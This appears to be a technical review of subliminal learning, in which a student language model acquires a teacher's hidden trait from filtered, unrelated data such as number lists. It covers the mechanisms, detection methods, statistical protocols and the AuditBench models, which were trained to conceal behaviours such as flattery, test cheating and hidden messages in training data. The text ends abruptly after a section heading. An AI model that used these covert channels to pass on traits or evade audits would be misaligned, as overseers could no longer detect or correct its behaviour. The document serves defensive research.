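# Detecting hidden trait transfer between language models: test sets, interpretability tools and monitoring during training

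## How a trait passes between models through unrelated data

Hidden trait transfer occurs when a language model picks up a behavioural trait from another model through training data that has no visible connection to the trait. Researchers usually call it subliminal learning. The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. The trait can be harmless, such as a favourite animal, or serious, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues first described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. They found it with lists of numbers, computer code and written-out reasoning, even after they had filtered out explicit references to the trait. Developers routinely train models on text from other models, so the effect could occur by accident or by design.

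A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary, and it writes by drawing from those probabilities. It computes them layer by layer, using stored numbers called weights and producing intermediate values called activations.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples, so that its weights shift and the examples become more probable. In distillation, another model supplies what the student learns from: either the text it wrote or its full next-token probabilities. Many of the experiments use a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

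W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits the number of directions in which the update can change W₀, and α scales the size of the update.

### The number experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experiment and its variations. The experimenter gives an ordinary chat model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it that it loves owls and should put that love into its answers. This model, called the teacher, then receives thousands of requests unrelated to animals. One example in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more values of at most three digits. The teacher's continuation begins 654, 823, 571.

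A filter removes every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining request-answer pairs and never sees the owl prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used 10,000 such pairs per dataset in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that named the teacher's animal.

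That count means little by itself, because models have favourites even before they train on the teacher's data. The Qwen model in the Nief experiments already answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. Researchers therefore train a control student in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait, and measure the transfer as the difference between the two students. The difference can be very large. When Feng and colleagues trained a student with a rank-1 LoRA adapter on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, it named the cat in 87% of its answers. A student with all its weights trained on the same lists reached only 3%. With enough distinct examples, full training also passes on the preference, which contradicts the claim that LoRA creates the effect.

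### Why shared starting weights make it possible

Cloud and colleagues accompanied their experiments with a mathematical argument. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, restate it in simple terms. Write θ₀ for the weights that teacher and student have in common at the start. Fine-tuning the teacher to have the trait moves it to θ₀ + εd, where d is a direction of length one in the space of weights and ε is a small distance. Training on the teacher's numbers then moves the student by a small step δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

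‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ · d)

so it shrinks whenever δ has a positive component along d and the step is short enough.

The reason to expect a positive component follows from a linear approximation in Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. Let J hold the derivatives of the model's outputs on the training inputs with respect to its weights. Near θ₀ the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about εJd. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, is δ = ηεJᵀJd, and therefore

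δ · d = ηε‖Jd‖²

The square cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the change that gave the teacher its trait leaves its outputs on the number task unchanged to first order. The subject of the training data does not appear in the calculation, which requires only that both models start with the same J and the same outputs. If the student comes from a different base model, its outputs initially differ from the teacher's in ways unrelated to owls. Its first steps mostly reduce those differences, so δ · d could have any sign.

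A student can move towards the teacher without acquiring its trait. If P is the probability of answering "owl", a small step δ changes it by about ∇P · δ. Fine-tuning raised P in the teacher, so the part of δ that lies along d also raises P in the student. But the parts of δ at right angles to d can raise or lower P. A system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights, so applying the argument to a prompted teacher in the number experiment also requires assuming that some small weight change would have imitated the prompt.

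The argument establishes the direction of the effect but not its size. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned digits from labelled images. The student had the same starting weights but learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. It still classified digits with 55% accuracy on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the final accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%.

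In the same runs, the update pointed slightly towards the trait on 78% of steps. The mean cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was below 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned component from the updates, digit accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. So an alignment that is barely detectable on any one step can produce all of the transfer over many steps, at least in a network this small.

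More training data can strengthen the transferred trait, because small training steps in the same direction add up. Hatami and colleagues point out that this holds only while new examples keep pushing the student the same way on average. In their experiments on models that take both images and text, the student of a biased teacher chose the target animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than the control did.

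### Where the signal sits

Knowing that the weights move in a certain direction does not help an auditor decide what to examine in a list of numbers or in a model's activations. Researchers have proposed several candidates.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, propose that entangled tokens carry the trait. A model represents tens of thousands of tokens in only thousands of internal dimensions, so some unrelated tokens must share directions. Raising the probability of "owl" then also raises that of "087". The teacher writes "087" slightly more often, the student learns to do the same, and the student's probability for "owl" rises too. They found that telling a Qwen model it loves the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90% without any training. They also found that, for most animals, the entangled numbers were over-represented in that animal's dataset.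 But when they stopped GPT-4.1 nano from writing tokens with a probability below 5%, transfer of the owl preference fell only from 60% to about 28%. They conclude that low-probability tokens are part of the explanation.

Later work has weakened the case further. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer does not need entanglement across the vocabulary. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured how well the similarity between the fixed output vectors of animals and numbers predicts the prompting effect. The mean correlation was 0.188 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Those models had frozen weights, so even a strong correlation would not have shown what happens in training. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl,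 2026) reports that entanglement has a causal role in the number setting but is not the dominant carrier, where "carrier" means the part of the model whose removal stops the trait from passing.

Schrodi and colleagues propose instead that the student learns the trait from a small set of divergence tokens. These occur at the few positions in a list where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one would choose different tokens. When the researchers left these tokens out of the training objective, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that fine-tuning a single early layer was enough to produce the transfer.

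On this view, context matters because whether a number is a divergence token depends on what came before it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They recorded how often a biased teacher used each number as the first in its answer, then built artificial lists by drawing every number independently from those frequencies. This removed any information carried by the order of the numbers or their link to the request. The lists still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in Pythia-160M models and 5–36% in OLMo models of about a billion parameters. In earlier experiments with GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling teachers' numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer. Models probably differ in how much of the signal lies in number frequencies alone. An auditor who only counts numbers would therefore detect much of the signal for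 some models and miss most of it for others.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues study the model's activations rather than its text. A steering vector is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour in one direction. They averaged the change that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations and used the result as a steering vector. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all the transfer, and replacing the prompt with the vector brought transfer back. Training had shifted the student's activations in a closely similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

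Their account also explains why some traits do not pass. Across 16 animals in a Qwen model, the strength of transfer correlated at 0.75 with how well adding the vector directly changed the model's favourite animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector had no effect, and the students did not acquire the preference.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report results that conflict with this. In their Gemma and Llama models, students of steered teachers learned to imitate the steering vector, but students of prompted teachers did not, although they acquired the preference just as well. Part of the disagreement may come from how imitation was measured. Blank and colleagues compare the student with the shift that the trait prompt causes, whereas Hadley and Gultepe compare it with a vector built from requests such as "Tell me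 about" a given animal. Hadley and Gultepe also froze the student and trained only a single steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers. The trait did not transfer reliably, which is harder to attribute to measurement. For prompted teachers, the single vector is best treated as a good approximation in some models, and Blank and colleagues also do not call it the whole explanation.

Hadley and Gultepe also asked why numbers and animals should be connected. The connection could be meaningful, as when a cat-loving model writes more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, or it could be an accident of the weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken a meaningful connection and create more accidental ones. Transfer rose 1.9 times in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama, over ten random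 seeds. This suggests that the connection is accidental, which would explain why a tiger-loving and a lion-loving teacher need not write similar lists. The evidence is still thin, because they tried one kind of noise on two fairly small models, mostly with eight animals. Connections that strengthen with added noise also may not be the main way traits pass between unaltered models.

These accounts overlap. A trait prompt could shift activations roughly along one direction, and accidental connections in the weights could turn that shift into slight preferences for some numbers over others. Those preferences would show mainly when the model was almost equally likely to choose either of two numbers.

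### When transfer appears and when it does not

Sharing a base model increases transfer the most. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models. Tang and colleagues have since detected it between many such pairs. They trained large numbers of students and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. In the table below, "starting weights" are the random weights a model has before pretraining, the first long phase of training on general text. The gains are medians among only the students that beat every control, so they make the weaker conditions look stronger than they are.

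| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
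| OLMo, different starting weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Pythia and OLMo, either way round | 14% | 2.5 |

In OLMo, sharing the pretraining text helped transfer slightly more than sharing the starting weights. This is compatible with the mathematical argument, which concerns the weights when fine-tuning begins. By then, models that started with the same weights have diverged if they were pretrained on different text. Some individual cross-model gains in Pythia were large, up to 86 points between models with the same starting weights and up to 61 between models that shared neither starting weights nor data order. But the largest gains often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

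Number lists also carry limited information about the teacher. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a student that wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities for it. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and among the 160-million-parameter models, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Using a teacher and student from different families therefore gives some protection when the student trains on sampled numbers, but much less with this kind of distillation. The teacher doesn't have to write the data either, since logit-linear selection uses its probabilities only to pick examples from an existing dataset.

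Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppress the transfer, but paraphrases written by the biased teacher can carry the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a prompt declaring love for an animal and had it paraphrase ordinary sentences. The paraphrases were faithful, yet students trained on such data can take on the preference. A teacher can phrase the same sentence in many ways, and its choice of wording can carry the trait much as its choice of numbers does. Paraphrasing is therefore not a safeguard if the suspected model does it.

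How strongly a student shows the trait also depends on the system prompt, so a test that uses only one prompt can miss it. Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, using a rank-32 adapter and Qwen's default system prompt. The student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time under that same prompt, 12.9% with an empty prompt, and 19.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. For cats and eagles, they restored most of the effect by switching the adapter on only at the tokens of the word "Qwen".

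### Where a detector can act

A detector scores a dataset or a model and raises an alarm if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise the alarm, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that do not. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each real one when harmful cases are rare. If one dataset in a thousand is harmful, a false positive rate of 1% means about ten false alarms for every harmful dataset.

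An auditor can take such a score at four points. The first is before training, when only the data is available. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, which can roughly recover the teacher's trait prompt from the dataset, even when the dataset does not pass the trait on. A signal in the data is therefore evidence about the teacher, but whether the student will pick up the trait also depends on the training recipe.

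An auditor can compute the first fine-tuning update without applying it and check whether it points towards a suspected trait. This test is based on the shared-weights argument. It is difficult because the update's alignment with the trait may be tiny on a single step, a problem that Kitkana and Arora measured.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, let researchers measure a signal repeatedly as it grows. Blank and colleagues tracked the similarity between the student's activation shift and the teacher's vector over the first 1,000 steps. The similarity rose steadily, but it stayed near 0.1 for a student trained on neutral numbers. They already knew which trait to look for, because the vector came from the teacher's prompt.

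After training, the auditor can question the student and compare its activations with those of the base model. The auditor can measure the final behaviour directly only at this stage, and the questions must still cover the right trait under a system prompt close enough to the one used in training.

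## Measuring whether a trait has been passed on

To judge how good a detector is, researchers need cases where they know whether the trait transferred. They find out by training student models and questioning them, but small decisions in either step can make a clear case of transfer look like no transfer.

### A procedure for establishing transfer

Most experiments test for a favourite animal, following Cloud, Le and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning*, because one word in the answer shows whether the student has the trait. The teacher must show the trait itself, since otherwise a negative result doesn't show that transfer failed. Even a teacher with a strong trait may pass on little of it. Tang and colleagues trained 102 teachers, all copies of Pythia-160M, to prefer dogs, and 60 of them gave "dog" a probability above 0.99 on new questions. The preference in the students of those 60 teachers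 ranged from 0.036 to 0.968. Experimenters should also fix the list of traits in advance and report those that fail to transfer. Keeping only the animals that transfer well exaggerates the effect and makes a detector tested on them look better than it is.

The questions need varied wording, and the experimenter should hold some of them back. Tang and colleagues wrote three sets of 50 questions, one for training the teachers, one for choosing the settings, and one for the final result. If an experimenter tries eight learning rates and reports the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. Tang and colleagues also used 20 prompts where an animal would be out of place, such as "Two plus two is". On these prompts, the probability of the teacher's animal rose by 0.018, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 on the preference questions, depending on the animal. So the students had acquired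 a preference and weren't just writing the animal's name everywhere.

Searching the answers for the animal's name is simple but can mislead. Nief and colleagues found that students of teachers with a preference for wolves often answer "wolverine", which a search for "wolf" does not count. A preference can also grow for some time before it appears in any answer, because common sampling settings discard a model's least likely tokens. An experimenter who has the student's weights can read the probability of the animal's name directly.

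The result must then be compared with that of a control student, because training on numbers changes a model's preferences whatever the teacher prefers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a Qwen model choosing among 30 colours put 88.5% of the probability on blue before training. Early in training, blue became less likely for 29 of the 30 teacher colours, while most other colours became more likely. Compared with the untrained model, almost any of these students would seem to have learned to like its teacher's colour. A control student drifts in the same way, so subtracting its result removes most of the error. If the teacher acquired its trait by fine-tuning, the control's teacher needs comparable fine-tuning. For some experiments, Tang and colleagues trained placebo teachers on documents of the same kinds and lengths that mentioned no animals.

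The control must also answer under the same system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default prompt. When tested under the ChatGPT prompt, these students answered "wolf" 15.5–19.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The difference is probably not partial transfer but an effect of the ChatGPT prompt, which would make this model name wolves more often even without the training. The rate hardly changed with the rank of the LoRA adapter, whereas under the training prompt it ranged from 1.0% to 50.4%.

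Finally, the experimenter should check that the student can still write, for instance by measuring its prediction error on ordinary text, as Tang and colleagues did.

### How many answers and how many students

Suppose a control student answers "owl" 12% of the time, and the experimenter wants to notice if the other student's true rate is 20%. If the answers are independent, the number needed from each student is roughly

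n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.12 and p₂ = 0.20, n is about 325.

The usual protocol of 50 questions asked 100 times each yields 5,000 answers. Because answers to the same question resemble each other, they carry less information than 5,000 independent answers would. With a correlation of 0.1 within each question, they are equivalent to 5,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 459, independent answers. That is still enough to show that these two students differ, but the experimenter usually wants to know whether the teacher's trait caused the difference. Two students can also differ because of chance in the data or in the training.

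Nief and colleagues separately varied the random seed used to generate the teacher's numbers (the data seed) and the seed used to train the student. Most of the variation between students came from the data seed. Divergence tokens may explain why. If a few positions in the lists carry most of the signal, a new data seed produces lists with different ones, while a new training seed only changes the order in which the student sees the same ones.

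An invented example shows how much this matters. Let the student's rate vary with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between datasets, and 2 points between training runs on the same dataset. With D datasets and T runs on each, the variance of the average is about

6²/D + 2²/(DT)

The average of six runs on one dataset has a standard error of 6.1 points. The difference between two such averages, one for the trait and one for the control, has a standard error of 8.6 points, so an effect of 8 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. Using six datasets with one run each requires the same amount of student training and reduces the standard error of the difference to 3.7 points. An 80% chance of detecting the 8-point effect would require about 11 datasets on each side, or 5 if datasets varied by only 3 points. In the Nief experiments, one run took just under an hour on a single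 GPU, including writing the data and questioning the student, so 11 datasets on each side would take about a day.

An auditor who has received one dataset cannot draw another from the same teacher, but can train several students on it. These repeated runs are appropriate when the question is whether this dataset transmits a trait, because any effects of its peculiarities count. The controls still need different neutral datasets, to show how much a harmless dataset can change a student's score. A simple test is whether the suspect student scores above every control. With 19 controls, a student trained on a harmless dataset would do so by chance one time in 20.

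Tang and colleagues used a test of this kind because an average can miss a trait that passes to only some students. Among Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, 5,010 students scored above every control. When the researchers shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times, the count exceeded 586 in only 5% of the shuffles.

### When the student learns a related trait

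A test that asks about only one animal can still produce a false negative. A fuller test involves training one student for each teacher trait and scoring every student on every trait. The results form a trait-transfer matrix, with teacher traits as rows and student answers as columns. Some researchers call it a confusion matrix, after the tables that show which categories a classifier mixes up.

In this invented example, each cell shows how much more often the student names the animal than a control student does, in percentage points.

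| Teacher's trait | Student answers "owl" | Student answers "eagle" | Student answers "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl | +1 | +13 | −2 |
| Eagle | 0 | +17 | −2 |
| Cat | −1 | 0 | +10 |

The owl teacher's student changes by only one point on owls but shifts strongly towards eagles. Training on numbers alone does not explain this shift, because the cat teacher's student does not show it. An auditor who tested only for owls would miss the shift and conclude that no trait had been passed on.

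Averages over the matrix can hide the same thing. The diagonal cells, where teacher and answer match, average 9.3 here and the others average 1.3, a difference of 8 points. That is good evidence that traits pass in general, but it isn't evidence about the owl teacher in particular. Transfer from owls to eagles even reduces the difference, because it raises the off-diagonal average.

Zhao and Zhong built matrices of this kind with 30 traits each. They measured changes in log-probability, which can reveal movement in answers that the student still rarely gives:

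SL(z, z′) = average over questions q of log [p_z(z′ | q) / p₀(z′ | q)]

Here p_z is the student trained on data from a teacher with trait z, p₀ is the untrained model, and z′ is the answer. Values are in nats, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Because the formula measures change from the untrained model, any shift shared by all students appears in every row. To study the pattern, they subtracted each row's and each column's average and added back the overall average, so that an answer all students give more often no longer stands out.

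The experiments covered cities, animals and colours across five open models and several kinds of training data. In all 30 conditions, transfer between different traits was stronger within a group, such as shades of red or animals of one type, than between groups. In some cases, testing only the teacher's trait would have been misleading. An emerald-loving teacher could raise "green" more than "emerald" in its student. Relative to a control student, the student of a vermilion-loving teacher gained 0.16 nats for vermilion, 6.21 for scarlet and 10.89 for red.

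Of 900 students, 678 (75.3%) gained more for at least one other trait than for the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still came first in about a quarter of cases, far more often than the 1 in 30 expected if the answers were in random order. The ranking used the uncorrected gains, so general drift accounts for some of the top-ranked traits. But in 508 cases a trait from the teacher's own group gained more than the teacher's trait, and ranking the final probabilities instead gave broadly the same result.

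Teachers with more than one trait complicate the test further, because a student can acquire one of its teacher's preferences and still score negative for the other. Zhao and Zhong gave some teachers two favourite colours and compared each student with a control whose teacher loved two unnamed colours. One colour rose above the control and the other fell below it in 58% of pairs when the two colours shifted the teacher's activations in opposing directions, and in 22% when the shifts were similar.

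An auditor cannot list every possible trait, but testing for traits closely related to the suspected one is easy because it requires only more questions, not more training. If the suspected trait is sympathy for one politician, the questions should also cover that politician's allies.

### Does the effect depend on LoRA?

The strongest challenge to the phenomenon came from Nief and colleagues, who concluded that LoRA creates it. They repeated the number experiment at many adapter ranks, each time with 10,000 lists, three passes through the data and the same learning rate. The table shows how often, in per cent, Qwen students named their teacher's animal.

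| Animal | Untrained model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

For each animal, the effect peaks at some middle rank, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They suggest that a student could match the teacher's numbers by learning the digit frequencies directly, but at some ranks it instead finds a solution entangled with the animal preference.

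The table also shows that testing at a single setting can easily mislead. An auditor using rank 128 would find a very strong preference for eagles and none for cats, but at rank 8 the clearest preference would be for cats. The system prompt used during training matters just as much. When Nief and colleagues trained and questioned the student under the ChatGPT prompt, the wolf rate at rank 8 rose to 97.9%, while the cat rate was 0.6%.

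Part of the curve probably reflects using one learning rate for all ranks. With the scaling used in these experiments, low-rank adapters need a higher learning rate than high-rank ones. Tuning the rate separately for each rank lets the preference transfer at low ranks too, even with only 10,000 lists.

Tang and colleagues tested the claim about full training directly. They used one dog-loving and one lion-loving Pythia-160M teacher, and every student of a given teacher made 20 passes through the same 10,000 lists. They varied whether the student trained all its weights or only an adapter, and which optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, it used. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to every weight, while the more common AdamW adapts the step for each weight. For each combination they tried a range of learning rates, with three seeds, each with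 a matching control.

Full training with AdamW passed on neither preference at any of the eight learning rates tested, which agrees with the Nief result. Full training with SGD passed on both, though more weakly than LoRA did, especially for lions. Under LoRA, SGD worked at least as well as AdamW but needed a learning rate several hundred times higher. Nief and colleagues also found that the optimiser made little difference with LoRA, so the optimiser may matter mainly when all the weights are trained.

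The students that acquired the preference also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with their error rising by roughly 1 to 4 nats per token, more than in the controls. At the chosen setting for full training with SGD, one of the five dog students predicted text no better than a model that uses only the frequency of each token. Damage alone does not create the preference, because an AdamW setting that did at least as much damage did not pass it on. Still, the result proves that transfer can happen without LoRA, but is weaker evidence that it happens in a usable model. AdamW can also pass on a preference during full training when there are enough distinct examples, so its failure with 10,000 lists does not mean that it always fails.

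The claim that LoRA creates the effect is therefore wrong, but the experiments behind it show that a negative result applies only to a narrow range of training settings. If a developer finds no transfer using the recipe that produced the finished model, that result is relevant to the model. It is much weaker evidence that the dataset is safe to publish, because other people will train on it with other ranks, optimisers and prompts. To support a claim that the dataset is safe, an auditor should at least vary the rank, the learning rate and the amount of data. The auditor should also test a case where a trait was planted on purpose, because a negative result cannot clear the dataset if the test misses a trait known to be there.

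The measured transfer also depends on the student model. Tang and colleagues used copies of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining as teachers and students, and trained the students on the teachers' full next-token probabilities. Teachers from step 2,000 passed a preference for bears to later students in all 33 sets of comparisons. Later teachers, whose own preference was stronger, passed almost none to a student from step 2,000. A weak result may therefore mean that the student tested learns such signals poorly, and that the same data would affect another student.

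### Test sets for transfer

Animals and numbers remain the standard test because the filter is strict and the scoring is cheap. Their weakness is that a detector tuned to number lists may fail on anything else. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, widened the range of data while keeping the animals. Their collection has eight tasks:

- five kinds of word list, made of colours, names, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals;
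- step-by-step answers to common-sense questions;
- step-by-step answers to school mathematics problems;
- summaries of news stories.

Egan and colleagues built the word lists by replacing the numbers in the original task with words. For each task, a Qwen model prompted to love an animal generated the data, and a rule-based filter and GPT-4.1 removed references to that animal. They trained each student on 10,000 examples using a rank-8 LoRA adapter. They tested nine animals with five random seeds, and compared the students with controls whose teacher had a neutral prompt. They built the collection for STIFLE, a method of searching for an unknown trait in the weight changes of several students.

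All eight tasks passed on some preferences, but unevenly. Lists of names transferred the preference strongly for all nine animals, while results for colours and instruments varied more. In news summaries, the preference for whales transferred at close to 100% and the preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. A detector's score on this collection will therefore depend on which animals and tasks the evaluator counts as positive. Evaluators should base the label on the student's measured behaviour, because labelling by the teacher's prompt alone would count the giraffe summaries as transfer.

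In both reasoning tasks, students showed little preference when Egan and colleagues asked the standard questions. The preference appeared more often when the researchers added an instruction to reason step by step, which made the questions resemble the training data. An evaluator who used only the standard questions would have underestimated the transfer.

*Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* examines a trait with no subject matter, a preference for one answer letter, such as C, in multiple-choice questions. The bias transferred in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10. By the formula above, confirming a shift of 0.2 points around a rate of 25% would take more than 700,000 answers from each student. In Phi-3-medium, the experimenters found a clear internal direction for the bias and could control it, yet the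 model did not choose the letter more often. A behavioural test would find no transfer here. That result would be misleading if later training or a different prompt could bring the bias out, which is a reason to record internal and behavioural results separately.

Evaluators can measure harmful traits differently, using the transfer ratio, which is in effect the share of the teacher's change in behaviour that reappears in the student. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues steered two teachers at several strengths and trained students only on harmless data. They then gave the students 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. In Llama-2, transfer appeared sharply once the steering passed a certain strength, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.32. In Qwen, transfer grew continuously, with ratios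 up to 0.61. A test with one mildly steered Llama-2 teacher could therefore have missed the effect. Evaluators should also treat small differences between ratios with caution, because the test used only 100 prompts.

### AuditBench: finished models with hidden behaviours

In the preference tests, the evaluator knows which trait to look for, but an auditor who receives a finished model often does not. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this situation. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or inventing citations about AI safety. In one behaviour directly relevant to teacher models, the model inserts hidden messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when that output appears to be meant as training data for other models.

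Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by training each behaviour in four ways. Half the models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. One version of this further training used only examples of concealment. The other, KTO, also penalised confessions and made the models harder to expose.

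The auditor in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and another model judges whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran this audit 16 times for every model and tool. The table gives some of the overall success rates.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
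|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilling, with many inputs from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and simulated user messages, with many inputs from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text completion, with many inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |

Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's answer. Simulated user messages come from asking the target to write the user's next turn, and raw text completion removes the chat format. Without the helper model, none of the three improved on chat. One reason is that the auditor often didn't use them. It never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

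Tools that read or alter the model's activations gave mixed results. Among models trained on documents and the weaker concealment examples, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but among KTO-trained models, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Good evidence also did not always lead to the right guess, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, in a model that cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, one tool found features for the format of test inputs and outputs. The auditor saw them but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

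How a model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and the weaker concealment examples. On models trained with demonstrations and KTO, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. A student model that picks up a hidden trait from number lists is trained on neither descriptions nor demonstrations of that trait. AuditBench contains no such models, so its success rates may not apply to them.

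Every target model in the benchmark also has a planted behaviour, and the auditor may make ten guesses. The benchmark therefore measures how often an auditor finds the planted behaviour, but it gives no false positive rate. Adding models without a planted behaviour would not completely solve this, because the original Llama model has its own quirks that an auditor could report correctly.

The preference tests have clean controls, but most of the traits they measure show up in a single word. A tendency to defer to users or favour one country may appear only in certain conversations, and a backdoor appears only when its trigger is present. Egan and colleagues left such conditional traits for future work. Most of the tests also train the student on one teacher's output and question it immediately afterwards. A developer would normally mix that output with other data and continue training, which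 could weaken the trait or change which prompts reveal it. Larger open models have also been tested less, since most of the measurements in open models come from those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

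## Why inspecting the text is not enough

Reading text to look for unwanted traits is faster and cheaper than training several students on every dataset, but it can miss some of them. Before training, a developer can filter the dataset with a list of forbidden words, a language model that judges each example, or human reviewers. This filtering can miss a trait that no single example expresses. After training, the developer can question the student and read its answers, but may still miss a trait that nobody thought to ask about, or one that appears only under conditions the questions don't reproduce.

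### How every example can pass a filter

A content filter checks each example separately for unacceptable meaning. Training adds up the effects of all the examples, so a pattern too weak to notice in any one of them can still change the student model a great deal.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a neutral model writes the number 747 in 1% of positions and a teacher model that prefers owls writes it in 1.2%. A list of ten numbers then contains 747 at least once in 9.6% of cases if the neutral model wrote it, and in 11.4% if the teacher did. Nobody could tell from one list which model wrote it, and a list containing 747 is not objectionable anyway. But across 10,000 lists from each model, 747 appears about 1,000 times in the neutral data and about 1,200 times in the teacher's. The neutral count has a standard deviation of about 31, so the gap is more than six standard deviations.

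Someone who knew to count 747 would easily find this shift. In real data the shifts probably involve many numbers, and the evidence on divergence tokens suggests that they depend on what came before each number. Reading each list more carefully doesn't help, because the lists contain no relevant meaning. Discarding the odd-looking ones doesn't help much either, since the same teacher wrote the rest. To find the pattern, an auditor needs a statistical test of how probable the whole dataset is under different assumptions about its author.

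### Filters tested on data that changed the student

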